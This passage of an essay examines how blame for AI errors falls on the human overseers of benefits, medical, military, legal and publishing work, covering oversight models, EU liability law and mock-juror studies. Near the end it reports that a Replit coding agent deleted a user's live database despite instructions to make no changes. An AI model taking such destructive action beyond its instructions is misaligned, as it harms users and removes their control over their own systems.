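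| Involved interaction | More than one, with no fixed limit | The driver and the planner settle times, stops and types of road together | The person has more influence, but it is hard to tell which answer led to the harm |

In mathematical terms, an endpoint action is a "many-one reduction", in which the program queries the human once and returns the answer as its result. An involved interaction is a "Turing reduction", in which the program can query the human repeatedly and continue calculating between queries.

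The model helps expose token oversight. An employee whose answers cannot change the result is only monitoring, even if the employer boasts that the employee answers a dozen questions about each case. Chiodo and colleagues think that oversight cannot be "effective" or "meaningful", as EU law demands, if the person can only approve or block a decision. They want regulators to push companies towards involved interaction.

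But counting queries does not measure how well a person can answer them. Chiodo and colleagues note that twenty yes-or-no questions are mathematically equivalent to one choice from a list of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, options, though a person can manage the questions and not the list. Like the ResQu model, their model also leaves out time. They cover such matters in a separate list of ways oversight can fail, which includes problems with the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws.

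The crash in Tempe shows why the separate list is necessary. Chiodo and colleagues class the Uber safety driver as a trivial monitor, although she could have steered or braked. Her lack of warning and the design of her job explain much more than the number of queries. (They also write that civil as well as criminal liability fell on her, but it was Uber that settled with the victim's family.)

#### The trade-off between explanation and responsibility

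Chiodo and colleagues argue that extended interaction between a person and a machine unavoidably makes it harder to say who caused a bad result, because their contributions become difficult to separate. The same interaction makes the decision easier to explain, since each question put to the person reveals something about what the machine is doing. If a system requires only a signature, its workings are opaque, but the person who signed is easy to identify.

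"Unavoidable" is too strong. If the company records each question and answer, an investigator can rerun the program with one answer changed and see whether the result differs. This could settle some cases but not all, because the person might then have answered the later questions differently.

A single signature is also misleading, because it shows who approved the result but not whether that person could have known better. An employer who chooses a design because it makes responsibility easy to assign may be choosing the one most likely to create a moral crumple zone. It would be better to give reviewers a real chance to improve the decision, even if that makes blame somewhat harder to divide.

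### A benefits officer with two minutes per file

Suppose Daniel works for an agency that pays disability benefits. An algorithm recommends paying or refusing each claim, and Daniel must approve the recommendation. He has two minutes per file and handles 200 files a day. The algorithm is wrong about one claim in twenty, so ten of the recommendations he sees each day are wrong. Examining a file properly, including its medical letters and payslips, takes twenty minutes.

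Daniel can catch mistakes that show on the summary screen, such as a birth date that makes a claimant 140 years old, but not a mistake that depends on the third page of a doctor's letter. To examine every file properly, the agency would need ten officers instead of one, which would probably cancel out the money it hoped to save by buying the algorithm.

The officer could instead examine only twenty of the 200 files, but do so properly. If he chose them at random, he would come across one of the ten mistakes on an average day. If the algorithm marked the twenty claims it was least sure about, and half of the mistakes were among them, he would come across five. The other 180 claimants, however, would get a decision that no person had considered. A rule that requires someone to look at every file may therefore produce worse decisions than one that lets the officer concentrate on the doubtful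 ones, provided the other claimants can easily ask for a review.

Daniel's authority matters as much as his time. In Chiodo and colleagues' terms, he is a trivial monitor if he can only approve the recommendation or send the file back. If he can enter a different decision, his role is an endpoint action. If the algorithm prompts him along the way to say whether a letter describes a permanent condition, and then recalculates, he is involved in the decision. But even with the authority to refuse, he might have a strong reason not to use it, because agreeing takes one click and disagreeing requires a written justification that takes ten minutes, the time he has for five other files.

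EU law gives the claimant some help. Two minutes is not long enough for a reviewer to consider all the relevant data, so there is a good argument that the decision is "solely" automated and that Article 22 of the GDPR applies. If a national law authorises the automation, the claimant's rights depend on the safeguards in that law. The AI Act treats systems that decide eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, but an agency already using its algorithm may have until August 2030 to comply.

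Suppose the algorithm misreads a doctor's letter, Daniel approves the refusal, and a woman who cannot work loses her home. The file contains Daniel's name and the time he clicked. He had little control because he never had time to read the letter. If the agency disciplines him and keeps the algorithm and the two-minute target, the case meets all three criteria for a moral crumple zone. If he had instead read the letter, seen the mistake and approved the refusal to avoid the paperwork, he would deserve some blame, and so would whoever required so much paperwork to correct an error.

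### Proof before deployment

One remedy is to require the agency to show that oversight works before relying on it. The agency could give its officers 1,000 old files containing 50 known mistakes, allow the usual two minutes for each file, and count how many mistakes they catch. If they catch only six, the agency cannot honestly call them a safeguard. The breast-screening study that Sánchez reviewed was close to such a test, and its result was not encouraging.

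People may concentrate harder when they know they are in a trial, so a good result would be less convincing than a bad one. The agency could reduce this problem by continuing to slip dummy files with known mistakes into the officers' ordinary work, as airport security does when it inserts fake images of weapons into baggage scans. Bad results should count against the agency's design and not the individual officer, or the tests would become another way to blame Daniel.

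The AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively". Regulators could interpret this as requiring measured performance, or they could accept a manual, a training certificate and a stop button.

### Institutional review

Ben Green proposed putting the burden on institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then examine this justification, and the agency could go ahead only after a democratic process approved it. The people who chose the algorithm and set the workload would have to defend their choices before anyone was harmed.

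This would improve scrutiny, because a review board can take months to examine a system, while Daniel has two minutes to examine its output. Kroll and colleagues argue more broadly for managing safety at the level of the organisation. They warn that some approaches to AI safety shift the control of risk to operators and users, and they recommend appointing senior safety staff and rewarding people who think critically about what could go wrong.

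Boards can rubber-stamp decisions too. Kroll and colleagues list "symbolic compliance" and easily gamed standards among hazards they found in past disasters. Longo describes how principles such as human control become audit trails and checklists, and then prompts on an operator's screen. Longo argues that these should be judged by whether they support human judgment or only demonstrate control on paper. It would be harder to satisfy a board with paperwork if it asked for the results of a test with known mistakes than if it asked whether a human was in the loop.

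### Liability for makers and deployers

Review before deployment will miss some problems, so the law also has to decide who pays afterwards. Htin starts from a formula that American courts often use for negligence, named after the judge Learned Hand. Someone is negligent if they skip a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that eighteen more minutes on a file would cost Daniel's agency €12, and that a wrongful decision costs a claimant €600. With one file in twenty wrong, P × L is €30. The precaution costs less than that, so skipping it is negligent, provided that a full check would have caught the mistake. But Daniel cannot give himself eighteen more minutes. The formula gives a sensible answer only if the court applies it to the agency, which could have hired more staff.

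Htin would do this by giving each party its own duties. Deployers would have to design the work around what people can do, for example by requiring judges to record a view before they see a risk score, or by showing reviewers when the system's output is uncertain. Developers would have to make systems that people can oversee. If an AI system caused a harm that nobody could explain, the court would presume the developer negligent unless the developer could prove that it had followed a recognised process for managing risk. The presumption would help victims who cannot inspect the software. The exception is more worrying, because a developer could follow such a process and still sell a system that no reviewer can check.

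The EU has gone further for some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect without proof of carelessness. Htin writes that if an AI system is too complex for a victim to explain how it caused the harm, the court must presume that it did. The victim still has to show that this is likely.

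Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink because someone else's mistake also contributed to the harm. If a defective diagnostic system and an inattentive doctor together injure a patient, the manufacturer owes the patient full compensation and can then try to recover part of it from others under national law. In Florida, by contrast, each percentage point of fault that the jury assigned to the driver reduced Tesla's compensatory damages. The European rule gives a manufacturer less to gain from blaming the operator when a victim sues, though the manufacturer may still argue that the operator's mistake was the only cause.

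Chiodo and colleagues suggest sharing liability when nobody can tell which human or machine decision caused the harm. They take their model from a 2006 British ruling on workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after exposure at several employers. The House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. Under that rule, victims lost part of their compensation if one employer had gone bankrupt, so Parliament reversed it for mesothelioma the same year and let victims recover the full amount from any one responsible employer. For AI systems too, holding the companies fully liable would protect victims better, and courts would not have to decide what percentage of the liability belongs to an employee like Daniel.

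The product liability directive would not help the woman who lost her benefits, because it covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not a purely financial loss from a wrong decision. The Commission also proposed a directive on fault-based claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025. She could still appeal against the refusal, or seek compensation from the agency under the GDPR if it had broken the rules on automated decisions. To get compensation, she would probably have to show that Daniel's review was a formality, so the agency would have to defend its two-minute target.

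## Doctors, soldiers and people who approve AI output, 2018 to 2026

Daniel, the benefits officer, receives advice and decides what to do with it, as do many doctors, soldiers, lawyers and programmers who work with AI. Elish based her concept on people who, unlike Daniel, had to take over a failing system, often within minutes. People who approve recommendations nearly always have the authority to reject them, so how much control they have depends on whether they have the time, information and freedom to use that authority.

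### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) applied the argument to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. In the arrangement they consider standard, software reads a patient's electronic records and recommends a treatment. The clinician examines the patient, asks what they want, and then accepts or replaces the recommendation. Under guidance from England's National Health Service, a healthcare professional must take the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. Lawton and colleagues fear that clinicians will absorb liability as a heat sink absorbs unwanted heat from a machine.

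Suppose the software recommends that a patient with diabetes start insulin. The clinician may not know what data the developers trained it on, or that it is less accurate for some ethnic groups. The recommendation may also make the clinician doubt their own assessment. The clinician can reject the recommendation, but that helps little if they can't tell when to do so.

Lawton and colleagues also explain why an injured patient in England would sue the clinician rather than the software company. The patient has to show that the clinician was negligent, and the clinician's employer then pays. To sue the company, the patient would have to find and prove a defect in an opaque program, which is slow and expensive. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but it appears not to cover software sold without hardware. A clinician who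 tried to recover some of the damages from the company would face the same problems, and the contract might rule out the claim.

So the clinician could take the blame even if nobody is biased or scheming, because a sensible lawyer brings the claim that is easiest to prove. The crumple zone metaphor is less accurate about money, since a hospital doctor's employer usually pays. But the employer pays only after the doctor is found to be at fault, and the doctor has to live with that finding. Lawton and colleagues note that clinicians involved in accidents can suffer depression, post-traumatic stress and worse. They expect AI to add to this, because a doctor can't learn much from a mistake that nobody can explain. Medical Economics (2025) reported that researchers at Johns Hopkins and the University of Texas at Austin also warned that assistive AI could increase doctors' legal risk and emotional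 strain.

### Faulted either way

Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) says that when a patient is harmed, a doctor may face a negligence claim either for rejecting an AI system's good advice or for following its bad advice. Medical Protection defends doctors against such claims, so it has an interest in moving the cost to developers. The report's two case studies are hypothetical, because negligence claims can take years to arise.

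In one, a 69-year-old woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting. Software wrongly recommends a higher dose, her doctor agrees, and a week later she needs surgery for a bleed. In the other, an AI system finds nothing on a man's chest x-ray. The radiologist, reassured by this, misses an abnormality that should have led to further tests, and the man later dies of lung cancer.

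Both doctors had nearly as much control as usual. The first could have asked whether a recent stomach illness made a higher dose risky, and the second could see the x-ray. Medical Protection accepts that both doctors keep some responsibility and wants the developer to share it. That is reasonable, but even if developers get too little blame, it doesn't follow that doctors get too much. The insulin example supports the doctor better, because the doctor has no independent way to discover the software's weakness.

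Negligence law requires reasonable care, not good results, so the doctor is in a bind only if the people judging the case use the outcome, or the AI's opinion, to determine what was reasonable.

### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, tested this with colleagues. Brown's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 members of the public judged lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, which differed in whether an AI system had also read the scan, what it had found, and whether participants learned its error rate. Brown reports the following results for the brain bleed.

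| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed the bleed too, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Bernstein thinks people tend to treat AI as magic, and become more sympathetic to the radiologist once they learn that it makes mistakes.

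Some of the rise to 75% makes sense, because this radiologist had a warning and dismissed it. But how unreasonable that was depends on how many of the warnings are false. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 18 of them along with 49 scans without one. Only 18 of its 67 warnings, or 27%, are correct. A radiologist using this system has to dismiss most of its warnings, but a jury will hear only about a correct warning that the radiologist dismissed.

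The same group ran a follow-up with 282 participants, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In both versions, the AI found the bleed and the radiologist missed it. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's warning. That fell to 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. A second reading is evidence of care, so participants had some reason to be more lenient. It also takes time, and AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether it would protect a radiologist when the AI misses something.

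#### American jurors and German doctors

In many countries a jury would not decide such a case. German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared 1,202 American adults with 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. It reused a story from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which had tested only Americans.

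In the story, a hospital's AI system recommends either a standard or an unusual dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer. Her doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Dose given | American public | German public | German doctors |
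|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepts | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejects | Unusual | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual | Accepts | Unusual | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Rejects | Standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice. This doctor departed from both the AI and normal practice, so the rating alone does not show that people defer to AI. Comparing the two doctors who gave the unusual dose is more revealing. Americans and German doctors rated this decision as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, while the German public saw no real difference. Medical training did not make people less inclined to defer to the AI. Still, every average was above the scale's midpoint, so no group thought any doctor's decision clearly unreasonable.

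These experiments provide evidence for only half of the bind. Doctors who overrule a correct AI system are judged more harshly, but those who go along with a mistaken one are not. In the Brown study, participants were slightly more lenient when the AI had also missed the bleed than when there was no AI. This is nearly the opposite of a liability sink, since the AI's mistake helped excuse the doctor's.

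Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported for Axios that researchers had found such doctors more likely to lose a malpractice suit. The safest course for a doctor who fears a lawsuit is therefore to agree with the AI, which defeats the purpose of having a doctor check it. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, expects radiologists to order extra scans rather than contradict a warning, raising costs for patients and everyone who pays for healthcare.

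Nobody can yet compare these findings with real verdicts because, as Tacconelli and colleagues note, there have been too few negligence cases over medical AI. The doctor was also the only defendant in the experiments. A jury that could divide damages between the doctor and the developer, as the Florida jury did between Tesla and the driver, might treat the doctor differently.

### Whether the doctor should answer for the decision

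In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, calls the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and accountable for any harm. Doctors who follow an AI system's advice must be able to explain why, even if the patient does well. Those who depart from the advice should write down their reasons and be ready to defend the decision.

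There is a good case for holding the doctor responsible. The doctor can examine the patient, order another test and find out what the patient wants. Patients also need someone who can explain the decision to them, and only a licensed professional is allowed to prescribe. Like the rule that makes a single pilot responsible for each flight, this rule gives doctors a reason to stay alert.

But part of the duty is unrealistic. The FSMB expects doctors to offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how an AI system reached its output, even when the algorithm is too complex for humans to understand. Under Porter and colleagues' test, people must be able to do the tasks they are given, and a family doctor can't explain an output that the system's developers can't explain. The doctor should only have to explain why the advice suited the patient. The FSMB also reasons that doctors accept this responsibility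 when they choose to use AI, but a hospital may make that choice for them.

Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, objected that the guidance would make doctors "solely liable", Law360 reported. The FSMB wrote "ultimately", which leaves room for others to be responsible too. His worry is still understandable, because medical boards can discipline doctors but not software companies. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) gives the physician final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment, but calls for legal liability to be shared in proportion to each party's role.

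Some doctors want more protection from liability for AI mistakes. Bettelheim (2026) reported their request in November in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*. A complete shield would give doctors less reason to check the AI's advice, and could leave an injured patient with nobody to sue where software companies are hard to hold liable. It would be better to make the companies liable first. Medical Protection wants Britain to copy the EU's new rules on defective products, which it expects to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December 2026. Patients in Northern Ireland may then be able to bring claims that patients in Britain can't.

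Lawton and colleagues also suggest that the software could predict the patient's blood test results and risk of a heart attack under each treatment, instead of recommending insulin, and leave the doctor and patient to discuss the predictions. This would give the doctor a more familiar job, but it wouldn't remove the problem. The doctor can't easily check a prediction either, and showing a much lower risk for one treatment effectively recommends it.

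### Soldiers and the "cooked apple"

*Bad, mad, and cooked* (Devitt, 2022) extends the concept to soldiers who use AI to choose targets. Armed forces often blame civilian deaths on a few "bad apples", who kill deliberately, or "mad apples", whose judgment has broken down under the stress of war. Devitt adds "cooked apples", conscientious people whose working conditions prevent them from using their own judgment, and who may be blamed for the result or blame themselves.

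Devitt argues that a person deserves blame only if they knew the situation, could act rightly and were free to decide. Suppose a program labels a group of men hostile, and an analyst has to approve or reject a strike on them. She doesn't know the situation if she can't inspect the infrared images and records of past movements behind the label, and she isn't free to decide if her superiors expect her to keep pace with the program. But because she can press "reject" at any time, the official record will show that she approved the strike with full authority.

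In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published a report by Yuval Abraham in which intelligence officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender marked as a militant, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They said they knew the program was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts examined targets independently.

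If the officers' account is accurate, they had far too little time to assess the evidence. But they knew how often the program was wrong, so they were less ignorant than Devitt's cooked apple. The same is true of anyone above them who knew the error rate and set the pace.

Devitt's own example, which did not involve AI, is the October 2015 attack in which an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. American investigators found that the crew had taken off in a hurry without a list of protected sites, and that communications equipment had failed in flight. These problems limited the crew's control. Devitt writes that nobody at a higher level took responsibility for the systems that led to the attack. But a passage Devitt quotes includes a general among the twelve people punished, and the penalties were reprimands, counselling,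 retraining and removal from command. This looks more like too little blame for everyone than too much for the crew. Devitt suggests using AI to recognise protected symbols that infrared sensors miss, which might have helped in Kunduz.

(Devitt also discusses the Uber crash in Tempe, and writes that a judge found the safety driver solely liable. No judge did, because she pleaded guilty to endangerment.)

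#### Moral injury

Moral injury is the psychological harm soldiers suffer when they feel their conduct in war has compromised them ethically. Devitt describes two ways working with AI could cause it. An operator may watch a target so closely that killing becomes unbearable, or may take the blame for a death that a whole system of people and machines produced.

The second extends Elish's account, which mainly concerns blame from other people, to operators who blame themselves too much. A fair inquiry may come too late to help them. Devitt cites a 2019 air force study in which 6.15% of pilots of remotely piloted aircraft had post-traumatic stress disorder, but stresses that most such pilots do not. These pilots control their aircraft themselves, so the figure can't show what AI adds.

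Devitt proposes asking operators, before a system enters service, when they felt informed, capable and free to apply their own considerations. This would take few resources and could reveal a job that nobody can do properly. But people can feel in control when they aren't, so the armed forces would also need to test whether operators catch known errors.

#### The commander's duty

Blame can extend beyond the operator to the commander. Devitt cites Miller (2020), who argues that AI leaves in place commanders' existing legal duty to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent their forces from breaking the laws of war. Commanders should therefore understand what a weapon can and cannot do, and limit where and for how long it operates.

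A commander can be to blame for accepting an error rate of one in ten and 20 seconds for each check, which partly answers Sparrow's worry that no one could fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by autonomous weapons. The operator can still be to blame too, because someone who sees a child on the screen and approves the strike knows enough to be responsible for it.

### Invented books, invented cases and a deleted database

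The stakes are much lower in publishing, and the person usually has more control. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had produced it for King Features, which sells material to newspapers. He told the news site 404 Media that he had used AI, had not checked the result and had no excuse.

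Buscaglia was right about that. Anyone can look up 15 titles in a few minutes, and he could have found the invented ones without understanding how a chatbot produces them, so he was not a moral crumple zone. But an editor at King Features or either newspaper could have made the same check, and the *Sun-Times* said that its newsroom had neither created nor approved the supplement. Buscaglia deserved some of the blame, but more of it should have gone to the companies that sold and printed the list without reading it carefully.

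In July 2025, Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, punished three lawyers at the firm Butler Snow for false citations in *Johnson v. Dunn*. One had used ChatGPT to add the citations to two court filings without checking them. The other two, whose names were on the filings, had not checked them either. Manasco reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not punish the firm, which had already restricted the use of AI.

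The two colleagues are more like Elish's operators, because they did not know that anyone had used AI. Even so, a lawyer who signs a filing vouches for it, and looking up a citation is quick. The decision to spare the firm is more debatable, since Uber's rule against phone use did not make Uber blameless. But Uber knew that its operators often broke the rule, and there was no comparable evidence against Butler Snow.

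In software, an AI agent can act before anyone approves the action. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor, was building an application with an agent made by the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised to keep test data separate from live data. As with the Therac-25, the user escaped most of the blame because the product was obviously defective.

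Programmers who review AI-written code are more exposed to blame. They could understand any ten lines if they tried, but may have no chance of understanding all 5,000 by the end of the day. If the code fails, others can easily point to the line the reviewer should have noticed.

### Where the concept is stretched

A better test of whether someone blamed for an AI system's mistake is a moral crumple zone is whether they could have checked the output, not whether they understood the system. Hardly anybody understands how these systems work, so a test based on understanding would excuse even a lawyer who cites an imaginary case. Book titles and legal citations are easy to check. A doctor can compare a dose of chemotherapy with the guidelines, though these may not settle whether an unusual dose suits the patient. A radiologist can look again at a scan the system has flagged, but may again see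 nothing. An analyst who sees only a program's verdict on a group of men has nothing to check it against.

The test has to cover the whole workload as well as each item, because an employer can set a target like Daniel's that leaves no time for even easy checks. A freelancer who decides how much work to take on has a weaker excuse.

The concept also requires that the blame protect a system or an organisation. Blame over the reading list did not protect AI's reputation, because coverage focused on the invented books. Lawton and colleagues wrote only that clinicians "risk becoming" liability sinks, and there are not yet enough real medical cases to show whether developers will escape blame.

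The radiology experiments don't fit the definition, because mock jurors were harshest on the radiologist when the AI had worked and the radiologist had overruled it. That blame may well be unfair, especially if most of the system's warnings are false, but it comes from comparing a person with a machine that happened to be right. Holding the developer liable for defects would not prevent this blame, because the AI had no defect, but telling jurors how often the system raises false alarms might.
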